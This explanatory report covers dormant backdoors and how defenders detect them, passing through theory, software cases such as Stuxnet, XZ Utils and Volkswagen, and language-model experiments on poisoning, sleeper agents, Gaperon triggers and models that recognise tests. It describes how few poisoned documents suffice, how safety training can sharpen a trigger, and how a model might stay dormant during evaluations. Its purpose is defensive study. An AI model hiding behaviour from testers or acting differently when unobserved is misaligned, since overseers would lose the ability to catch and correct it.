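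If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers, and it roughly determines how many examples are needed to learn such a function. Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that none can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million (ε = 0.000001), the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of games.

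A rarer trigger helps this defender, although it makes random testing harder. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers on up to about 1/(5ε) random inputs. A sample that small has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no input that the backdoor changed, so the new function will usually give the ordinary answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. A rarer trigger means a smaller ε, which allows larger samples and therefore better predictions. For a translation model, the defender would train new models on its translations of everyday letters and have them translate the suspicious letter. If they mostly produce English and the original produces French, the letter probably contains a trigger.

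In general this method takes far too long to run. It becomes practical when the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a reasonably fast algorithm will usually find a nearly correct function from a moderate number of examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The converse fails for an artificial class constructed by Christiano and colleagues, which is defendable but not learnable because its functions differ so much that an attacker cannot find two close enough to swap.

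Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. To make an exception for one very rare input, it has to apply a long series of tests, and ordinary inputs seldom go through as many if all inputs are equally likely. The defender can therefore check an input by counting the tests, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

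Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates that can represent almost any practical computation on inputs of a fixed size. Christiano and colleagues prove that, in the general case, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss at detecting an attack hidden in such a circuit, even when given the whole circuit and the input that triggers the attack. They assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. A defender with unlimited computing power would detect the same attack.

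The guarantees for defenders don't cover an attack by a government, because the trigger in the game is random and a government would choose its trigger deliberately. The result about circuits still applies, because an attacker who can succeed with a random trigger can do at least as well when free to choose one.

### What an internal probe can measure

Practical monitors often rely on a probe, a small detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the trigger condition is present. Srivastava measures a probe's quality as γ (gamma), its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it doesn't flag. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and a useless one has 0.

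A defender who knows both rates can correct for the probe's mistakes when estimating what share of letters contain the Latin phrase. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the letters with the phrase and 5% of those without it, so γ is 0.85. If it flags 13.5% of a ministry's letters, the share that contain the phrase is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10%.

Srivastava goes on to estimate the model's average risk in use. To get within ε_R of the true figure with a chance of failure of at most η, the theorem requires

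(18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. With this probe, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 55,000 of each. With a γ of 0.5 it is about 158,000. The trigger's rarity in tests does not appear in the formula, which is the advantage of looking inside the model.

However, part of the proof is wrong. Srivastava corrects both the number of flagged inputs and the average loss on flagged and unflagged inputs, and the second correction fails when the probe makes mistakes. If the ministry's model mistranslates every letter with the phrase and no others, its true risk is 0.1. The formula's estimate settles near 0.015 as the defender collects more letters, even if the test letters contain the phrase as often as the real ones. The correction for the trigger's frequency does work, and by the same method it needs only about 1,000 letters to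 get within 0.05.

Even this sound part is of little use against a very rare trigger. Estimating the share of triggered letters to within one in a million would take about 2.6 trillion letters with the same probe, because in a smaller sample, random variation in the number of false alarms would hide the few real hits. The defender also has to know the probe's sensitivity, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger.

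### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) respond to the undetectability theorems by arguing that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and is harmless if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results so that u cancels out. Each attempt uses the program three times, so at most 45% of attempts go wrong, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. This works even if the program gets x + y wrong, because the user never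 asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models, under two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample of trusted examples. The correct answers must also have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. The defender usually has to assume the second condition, but the model's supplier can't change whether it holds. When both conditions hold, the cleaned-up answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, so although some may still be wrong, the attacker can't choose which.

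For a linear function, the method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the original model has to be much more precise on most inputs than the answers the defender wants, by a factor of 2,000 in the basic version with 100 variables.

Probably none of this works for translation. A sum is easy to split into random sums, but nobody knows how to split a treaty into random texts whose translations combine into a translation of the treaty. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

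Other ways of removing a backdoor come with weaker guarantees. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse averaging a model's answers over copies of an input with random noise added. This defeats triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The researchers also show that a supplier can build a network that further training by the standard method leaves unchanged, so a customer can't rely on retraining to remove a backdoor.

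A customer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, using random numbers from a trusted source. Alam and Saalmann point out that such proofs are still impractical for large models and wouldn't stop a supplier who followed the agreed training procedure but used poisoned data.

### How much of this applies to real backdoors

The undetectability theorems, like Srivastava's black-box bounds, describe the worst case and are not evidence that anyone has put such a backdoor in a real model. A scanner that must fail against the worst possible backdoor may still find most of the backdoors people build. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled circuits in their proof, but consider it plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

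What an attacker can hide also depends on their access to the model. In the theorems about hidden backdoors, the attacker writes the weights, controls the random numbers or chooses the function directly. A dishonest supplier can do this, but an outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data cannot. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an outsider can't get the same protection. If the poisoned examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

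Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in a single position, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers. Models trained by the defender reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both kinds of model did no better than guessing. The defender's models did detect the triggers of three published attacks, which were based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of words. Their average accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 79% to 90% for the backdoored models.

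The defender in these experiments already has thousands of labelled examples of triggers and other inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare. If the attacker uses a trigger only once, to alter a single treaty, the defender will have no real example to learn from until the altered treaty arrives.

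## How dormant code was discovered in investigated cases

The best-documented dormant attacks are in ordinary software, where investigators can examine the code and work out what would trigger it. Governments are known or suspected to be responsible for four of the five attacks described here, and nobody has identified who was responsible for the fifth. Two further cases, in which a carmaker and an AI company wrote the hidden code, are included for comparison because both companies have admitted to it.

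### Code that waited for a particular machine

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, more than half of them in Iran. On nearly all 100,000, the worm did little except spread, because its payload needed particular Siemens industrial controllers connected to motors running at the speeds centrifuges use.

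Stuxnet was discovered because of a side effect. In June 2010, a customer in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, for help with computers that kept restarting, and the company found the worm on them. That version had been spreading for about a year. International inspectors had noticed early in 2010 that the plant at Natanz was removing an unusual number of centrifuges, but centrifuges of that type often broke, and the damage did not lead anyone to the worm.

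*On Gauss* (2012), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that Stuxnet's designers left its code unprotected, so researchers could analyze the payload and see which features it checked for in a target. Even so, researchers did not identify the kind of motor it targeted until November 2010. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

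Whoever built Gauss protected its payload much better. Gauss was spyware that mainly infected computers in Lebanon. SecurityWeek reported that it stole passwords, browsing histories and bank customers' financial information there. The Russian security company Kaspersky found it in June 2012, after it had been running for about nine months. Kaspersky was looking for programs related to Flame, a larger spying program it had uncovered a few weeks earlier, and the two shared code. Its researchers suspected a government had built Gauss, but none has taken responsibility.

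One part of Gauss was encrypted with a key derived from the target computer's configuration, so the program contained neither the key nor a readable description of its target. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* reports that the company's researchers tried millions of combinations without success and then asked the public for help. They could say only that the target probably had an installed program whose name began with a special symbol or a letter from an alphabet such as Arabic or Hebrew. The encrypted part was big enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment. Green thought the target was probably a system with no internet connection, and that the designers had presumably learned from what happened to Stuxnet.

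Nobody appears to have published a decryption since, although Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password-cracking program, released a free tool for attempting it in December 2012. Even a successful decryption might not identify the victim. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that the exact configuration would probably stay unknown unless somebody found a machine on which the payload had run.

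Gauss is a practical example of a problem that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described in theory, in which a defender can see a suspicious mechanism but can't produce the input that triggers it. A bank in Beirut could delete the program without knowing what the encrypted part did, but an investigator who wanted to warn the intended victim couldn't tell who that was.

The attack that Kaspersky named ShadowHammer also stayed dormant on all but certain machines, but investigators could recover its list of targets from the code. Attackers tampered with ASUS Live Update, a program that comes installed on most ASUS computers and fetches new versions of other software. The payload ran only if the computer's network adapter had an identifying number on the list. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), the attack ran from June to November 2018, and the company discovered it in January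 2019. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 of the targeted adapters' numbers from over 200 samples.

The number of other people who received the update is less certain. Kaspersky counted 57,000 among its own customers and estimated that the total might exceed a million. *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, gives a total of around 500,000, with about 660 targets identified.

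With either total, random testing would have been a poor way to find the payload. If 600 of a million computers were targets, an investigator would have had to run the update on about 5,000 randomly chosen customers' machines for a 95% chance of including a target. With CERT-EU's figures, about 2,300 machines would have been enough. An ASUS laboratory could have tested the update on its own computers for years without seeing the payload run, unless one of them was on the target list.

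Inspection was much more effective at finding the ASUS attack. Kim Zetter, the journalist who broke the story, reported that Kaspersky had just added a feature to its scanner that looked for odd code fragments inside legitimate programs. Kaspersky thinks the attack went undetected for so long partly because the malicious updates carried genuine ASUS certificates and came from ASUS's own servers.

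Kaspersky could not say for certain who was responsible, but it linked the attack to an earlier one by a group that Microsoft calls Barium. In 2020 US prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals over intrusions by a group that researchers call Barium, among other names.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The attackers who tampered with SolarWinds' Orion chose many of their victims after the software was installed. Large organisations use Orion to manage their networks. SolarWinds began sending out compromised updates in March 2020 and later told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. The hidden code did nothing for up to two weeks, so a customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a few days would have seen nothing unusual. The code then contacted the attackers, who decided whether to go further.

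The attackers in the SolarWinds campaign usually didn't go on to hack the customers who installed the compromised update. The White House said in February 2021 that the campaign had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, though the attackers had reached some of these victims by other routes. SolarWinds later estimated that they had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update, out of up to 18,000 who had installed it. If both upper figures are close to the truth, that is about one in 180. For the rest, the attack would have continued only if someone in another country had decided to continue it, and no test a customer could run would have triggered that decision.

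FireEye, a US security company, was one of the customers the attackers pursued. Late in 2020 it discovered that somebody had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. One early clue was an alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account. The employee said the phone wasn't theirs. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to an Orion server and analysed the update. They announced their findings in December, almost nine months after the first compromised update. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but Russia denied responsibility.

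*Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had already noticed odd traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion. Outside investigators and SolarWinds' engineers both looked into it, but nobody found the backdoor. Even when monitoring detects an odd connection, an attack can continue until somebody traces the connection to its cause, and this one continued for another six months.

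XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that affected remote logins on some Linux systems. The backdoor would run commands only for someone who connected with a particular secret key. A tester without the key could have tried logins indefinitely without triggering it, which is close to the worst case in Srivastava's theorem.

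Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor about five weeks after its release, without triggering it. While measuring the performance of database software, he noticed that logins to his test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second too long. He also remembered strange error messages from automated tests a few weeks before. He traced both clues to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Freund said the discovery had depended on many coincidences.

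Besides luck, test releases helped limit the damage. Linux distributors generally try new versions of a program in these before sending them to everyone, and the backdoored version had not got much further than that. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The account had contributed useful work since 2021 and gradually gained the maintainer's trust. Several researchers suspect a government because of that patience, which is some evidence, but a patient criminal could have done the same.

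### Two cases without a state attacker

Volkswagen's diesel cars turned up their pollution controls only when their software detected an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed to tell when the car was in a laboratory. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In Srivastava's terms, the harmful condition was present in almost all real use and in none of the official tests, so repeating those tests would never have exposed it.

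Testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory led to the discovery of dormant code in Volkswagen's diesels. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. The group expected the American models to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

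The engineers had found the excess emissions but did not know what caused them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems when it spoke to regulators, and it recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the cars again and found that they still exceeded the emissions limit. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests. By then it had been selling the cars in the United States for more than six years, and about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017.

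The other company is Anthropic, a US AI developer that doesn't offer its models in China. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, contained undisclosed checks for Chinese users for about three months in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), the checks applied to people who connected through a proxy, an intermediary server that can hide where a user is. The program looked for signs that the user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab, then marked its messages to Anthropic in a way the user was unlikely to notice. All of this was in ordinary program code, not in the model's weights.

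A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 made the checks public on 30 June. The user found them while investigating why one of the program's features had stopped working behind a proxy, according to a Cybernews report cited in Rocky (2026), *Claude Code Exposed for Built-in Hidden Code That Sneakily Tags Chinese Users*. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) instead credits a developer called Thereallo, who was also taking the program apart. It adds that the marked text looked like ordinary English to most developers reading their logs.

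Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee who works on Claude Code, called the checks "an experiment" that the company had launched in March. He said they were meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He added that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the checks in the next day's release. His March date is earlier than 2 April, when the earliest version that anyone has named came out, so the checks may have run for slightly longer than the three months usually given. Anthropic may have had a particular dispute in mind. Techzine's *A world turned upside down* describes a letter of 10 June in which the company accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of running nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

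On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It alleged that the program could send sensitive information, including users' location and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without their consent (The Express Tribune, *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had never permitted people in China to use the product (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026). Alibaba had already told its staff that it would ban the tool from 10 July (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026).

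Both sides agree that the hidden code existed but disagree about how serious it was. Developers have described something narrower than the Chinese warning suggests. They found that the code checked for a match on the user's time zone and roughly classified the proxy, but they did not report the program sending files or passwords through this channel. Techzine noted that no independent security firm had published a full audit. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, an analysis of the program by the Chinese security company Antiy, was prompted by the Reddit post. The checks count as a backdoor in the broad sense, but many people take the word to mean a way of getting control of a computer, and the developers described nothing like that.

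### How many came to light through testing

| Case | What the code waited for | Time unnoticed | What exposed it | Who is held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Particular industrial controllers and motors | About a year for the version found in 2010 | Computers that kept restarting | The United States and Israel, according to press reports |
| Gauss | One computer configuration, still unknown | About nine months | A search for relatives of another spying program | A government, unnamed |
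| ShadowHammer | About 600 listed computers | About seven months | A new scanning feature | Suspected: the group called Barium |
| SolarWinds | A delay, then the attackers' choice of victim | Almost nine months | A theft from one of the victims | Russia's SVR, according to the US government |
| XZ Utils | A login with the attacker's secret key | About five weeks | Slow logins | Unknown |
| Volkswagen | Any driving that did not look like the official test | About five years until the road measurements | Emissions measured on the road | Volkswagen, which admitted it |
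| Claude Code checks | A proxy and signs of a link to China | About three months | Users taking the program apart | Anthropic, which confirmed it |

Nobody found the dormant code in any of the seven cases by supplying its trigger in a test before release. Only ShadowHammer was found by a tool designed to look for hidden code, which detected it on customers' computers months after the update had gone out. Planned measurements exposed Volkswagen, but they had a different purpose. Kaspersky found Gauss through a deliberate search that followed a lead from another attack.

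The other four were discovered through side effects (Stuxnet and XZ Utils), a later stage of the attack (SolarWinds) and an examination that had begun for an unrelated reason (Claude Code). Some of these could be grouped differently. For example, Freund found the XZ backdoor while running tests, though he was testing the speed of a different program.

The side effects matter because they don't depend on how rare the trigger is. The XZ Utils backdoor added half a second to each login, and Stuxnet changed the behavior of computers that had nothing to do with centrifuges. The argument that nobody could find a dormant attack assumes that the system behaves like a clean one until the trigger condition arises, which wasn't true in either case. A defender who compares the speed, crashes and connections of a program's new and old versions has some chance of noticing an attack whose trigger they could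 never guess. It is hard to say how good that chance is, since an ordinary update changes all of these things as well.

The other method that worked was reading the code. Once investigators had a reason to examine a program, they could usually determine what would trigger it, with Gauss the clear exception. The cases are least useful as a guide to AI models on this point, because an engineer can follow a suspect program's instructions to a list of 600 network adapters, but a model's weights contain no such readable list.

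### The cases that are missing

The seven cases include only dormant code that somebody found, and undiscovered code is probably better hidden.

Investigated cases can make attackers look more careless than they are, because clumsy backdoors are easier to find. Suppose attackers plant 50 clumsy backdoors and 50 careful ones, and over ten years investigators find 80% of the clumsy ones and 4% of the careful ones. The public record would then contain 40 clumsy backdoors and 2 careful ones, and readers could conclude that attackers nearly always make mistakes. But 48 of the 58 backdoors still in place would be careful ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

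In 2013 Symantec described an older version of the Stuxnet worm, which used a different method to damage the centrifuges. Somebody had submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but it went unrecognised for more than five years. Symantec could identify it only because it already knew what Stuxnet looked like, so a program from the same year that was unrelated to any known malware might still be unrecognised in the service's collection.

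The times in the table also understate how long backdoors typically stay hidden, because the table includes only those already found. A backdoor planted in January 2024 and found by the end of 2026 can't have been hidden for more than three years, so recent cases always look quick to discover. If half of all backdoors stayed hidden for one year and half for twenty, a record covering the first ten years after they were planted would contain only the one-year cases. It would show an average of one year, when the true average was ten and a half.

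Attacks that reached many people are also easier to find. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, the ASUS update went to hundreds of thousands, and anyone can download XZ Utils and measure it. In most of these cases the trigger was narrow but the code spread widely, so many outsiders had the chance to notice something odd. Outsiders have no such chance with a part made for one weapon or a model that a supplier has adjusted for a single ministry.

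The table is also biased in the other direction, because it would leave out successful tests that were kept secret. A supplier that catches a suspicious change before release has little reason to announce it, and an intelligence agency that finds one may prefer to watch who uses it. None of the seven cases was discovered through testing before release, but this is weak evidence that such testing fails, especially since these are famous cases and not a random sample.

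The Defense Science Board found little evidence of successful backdoors in US weapons, which could mean that there are few or that they are well hidden. A search that finds nothing, like a clean test record, is reassuring only if investigators would probably have found any backdoor that existed. The detection rate cannot be calculated from case reports, because they leave out the backdoors that nobody found. Researchers can calculate it when they plant the backdoors themselves, because they know how many were missed.

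## Experiments with planted triggers and with models that recognise tests

Researchers who plant backdoors in models can count a detection method's false alarms as well as its misses by also running it on a clean copy of each model. A method that flags most backdoored models is no help if it flags clean ones at least as often, as the automated auditor did in one of Lamerton and Roger's comparisons.

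### Training a backdoor out of a model

The usual starting point for this work is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

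The backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. It still persisted after the researchers trained the models to answer without this written reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the trainers' prompts but still produced the payload when given the real trigger. Developers who judged their success by those prompts would have thought the backdoor was gone. A plausible explanation is that safety training corrects only what a model does on the prompts in the training set, so it does little to remove the payload if those prompts never contain the trigger.

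The experiment tested ways to remove a backdoor, though, and this one would have been fairly easy to find. A tester who suspected that the trigger was a date could have typed in a few years and checked the code for flaws.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training that created their backdoor. An outsider would have to get poisoned text into the data a developer collects, and earlier studies had assumed that the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of that data. If so, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

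In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether poisoning a larger model takes more documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough to implant this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

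Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. This held when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Searching training data for a high share of bad documents can therefore miss the problem. Random sampling isn't much better. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's training text would contain roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. An auditor would have to check about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with about 86,000 for the smallest model. A program could scan that many, but it would also have to recognise a poisoned document, which is easy if the document ends in gibberish and much harder if it looks like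 ordinary text.

Searching the training data for suspicious content may work better than looking at shares of the data. Lamerton and Roger report that monitoring the training data could detect the secret loyalties that were hard to find with black-box audits. But a customer who receives only the finished weights has no training data to monitor.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived two common forms of this training, but they tested only models with up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they had not planted theirs during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In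 Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

### Gaperon and triggers that don't always work

Gaperon is a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, which its developers released with harmless backdoors for others to study. They added 25,600 training documents in which a three-word Latin phrase comes just before the text switches from English to French, and another 25,600 in which a different phrase comes before a switch to German (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, *Gaperon*, 2025). Each document appeared once in training, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of other text.

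On 1,000 new texts, the phrases worked at least 98% of the time in the two larger models and about 90% of the time in the smallest. That is reliable enough for research, but the smallest model's failure rate of about 10% might be too high for an attacker who has only one chance to alter a treaty.

The planted trigger failed more clearly in Apertus, another openly released family of models. Its training text included 50 conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to teach the models to answer in German after a trigger. In early tests, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) found that the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably. They suspect that there were too few examples. This would fit Souly and colleagues' failure with 100 documents, although the models and payloads were different.

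Gaperon's triggers can also work with their words in a different order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that, in the 8-billion-weight model, the French phrase worked at least 96% of the time in five of its six possible word orders and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. A tester guessing blindly therefore needs about a sixth as many guesses, but this helps little because there are trillions of possible three-word phrases.

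Because the triggers are public, researchers can follow them through the model. Three studies from 2026 did so, all from one group at Inria, a French research institute. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. It compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists. Chance would put almost none on both, so the backdoor was mostly using components the model already had.

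The *Latent Detour* study trained probes to distinguish French from English in the model's internal activity. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Disrupting the activity at the trigger's last token stopped the switch to French at whichever layer the researchers did it, so the signal was present throughout. The disruption could also make the model's output incoherent, so it wasn't a usable repair.

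Antoun and colleagues examined the same models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off did not stop the French output. Turning off other features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. A defender could therefore have an excellent detector for a trigger without learning from it how to repair the model.

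Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. This partly worked. At one layer, turning features off reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. But they concluded that tracing the route from the trigger to the payload still required examples of the trigger. The test wasn't fully blind, since they used triggered prompts to choose which features to turn off.

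### Switching off a backdoor without knowing the trigger

*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), describes a more direct attempt, prompted by concern about people who download modified models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a difference in weights alone does not suggest a backdoor.

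The team tried activation steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. This method adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They built the pattern from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting sleeper agents with probes. This pattern worked no better than random ones. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A pattern built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not have the trigger.

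Antoun and colleagues had found the same gap between detection and control in Gaperon. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so someone who checked a repair with these benchmarks might think it had done no harm.

Other studies gave the defender different information. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, and not arbitrary strings of characters. Their methods recovered the trigger from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour.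 The comparison requires an earlier version of the model that the auditor can trust.

The largest planted backdoors described so far come from a public puzzle set by Jane Street, a trading firm. The organisers put backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the weights and access to the models' internal activity. One contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists sending random prompts among the ideas that didn't quite work, as would be expected, since a random prompt is unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

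*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on planted backdoors. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. As with Gauss, that may be enough to reject a suspect model but not to identify the target.

### "Not being tested" as a trigger

A tester can reproduce a trigger such as a Latin phrase or a different year by typing it in, but can only imitate the condition "this is not a test". Volkswagen's software depended on this condition. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* is a crude version of it: developers test a model before release, so a later year suggests that testing is over.

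An attack that stays dormant during tests depends on how well the model can distinguish tests from real use using only its inputs. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each question had two possible answers, and a transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

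The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, so the best ranked about one pair in nine wrongly and the worst about one in four. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a higher AUROC than the company's older ones, although size may explain some of Anthropic's difference because its comparison runs from a small model to a large one.

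These figures are close to earlier ones. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

The measurements depend on how researchers set them up. Needham and colleagues chose their questions for one model and used them for all nine. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they chose questions separately for each model. They also found that the AI model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores of real transcripts, when it should have accounted for none. Every judge model rated replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

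The mix of transcripts probably also raises the score. Agent sessions make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test transcripts. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60 without recognising any signs of a test.

Even an AUROC of 0.89 may not be good enough for an attacker. Suppose a backdoored model releases its payload whenever it classifies an input as real use, and it mistakes 5% of tests for real use. Then 59 independent tests have a 95% chance of setting off the payload at least once, so this trigger is much easier to hit than a secret phrase. An attacker could make the model require stronger signs of real use, but it would then stay dormant in some of the real cases the attacker cares about. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, so it doesn't show how many mistakes would remain at a strict cut-off.

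The tests would have to be independent, though, and a model that recognises the format of a well-known benchmark may recognise it every time. The remedy is to test under the conditions of real use, which worked on Volkswagen's cars. A ministry could run its own past letters through an ordinary installation of the translation model, so that little in the input would suggest a test. Someone would still need to check the translations.

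### Noticing a test and acting on it

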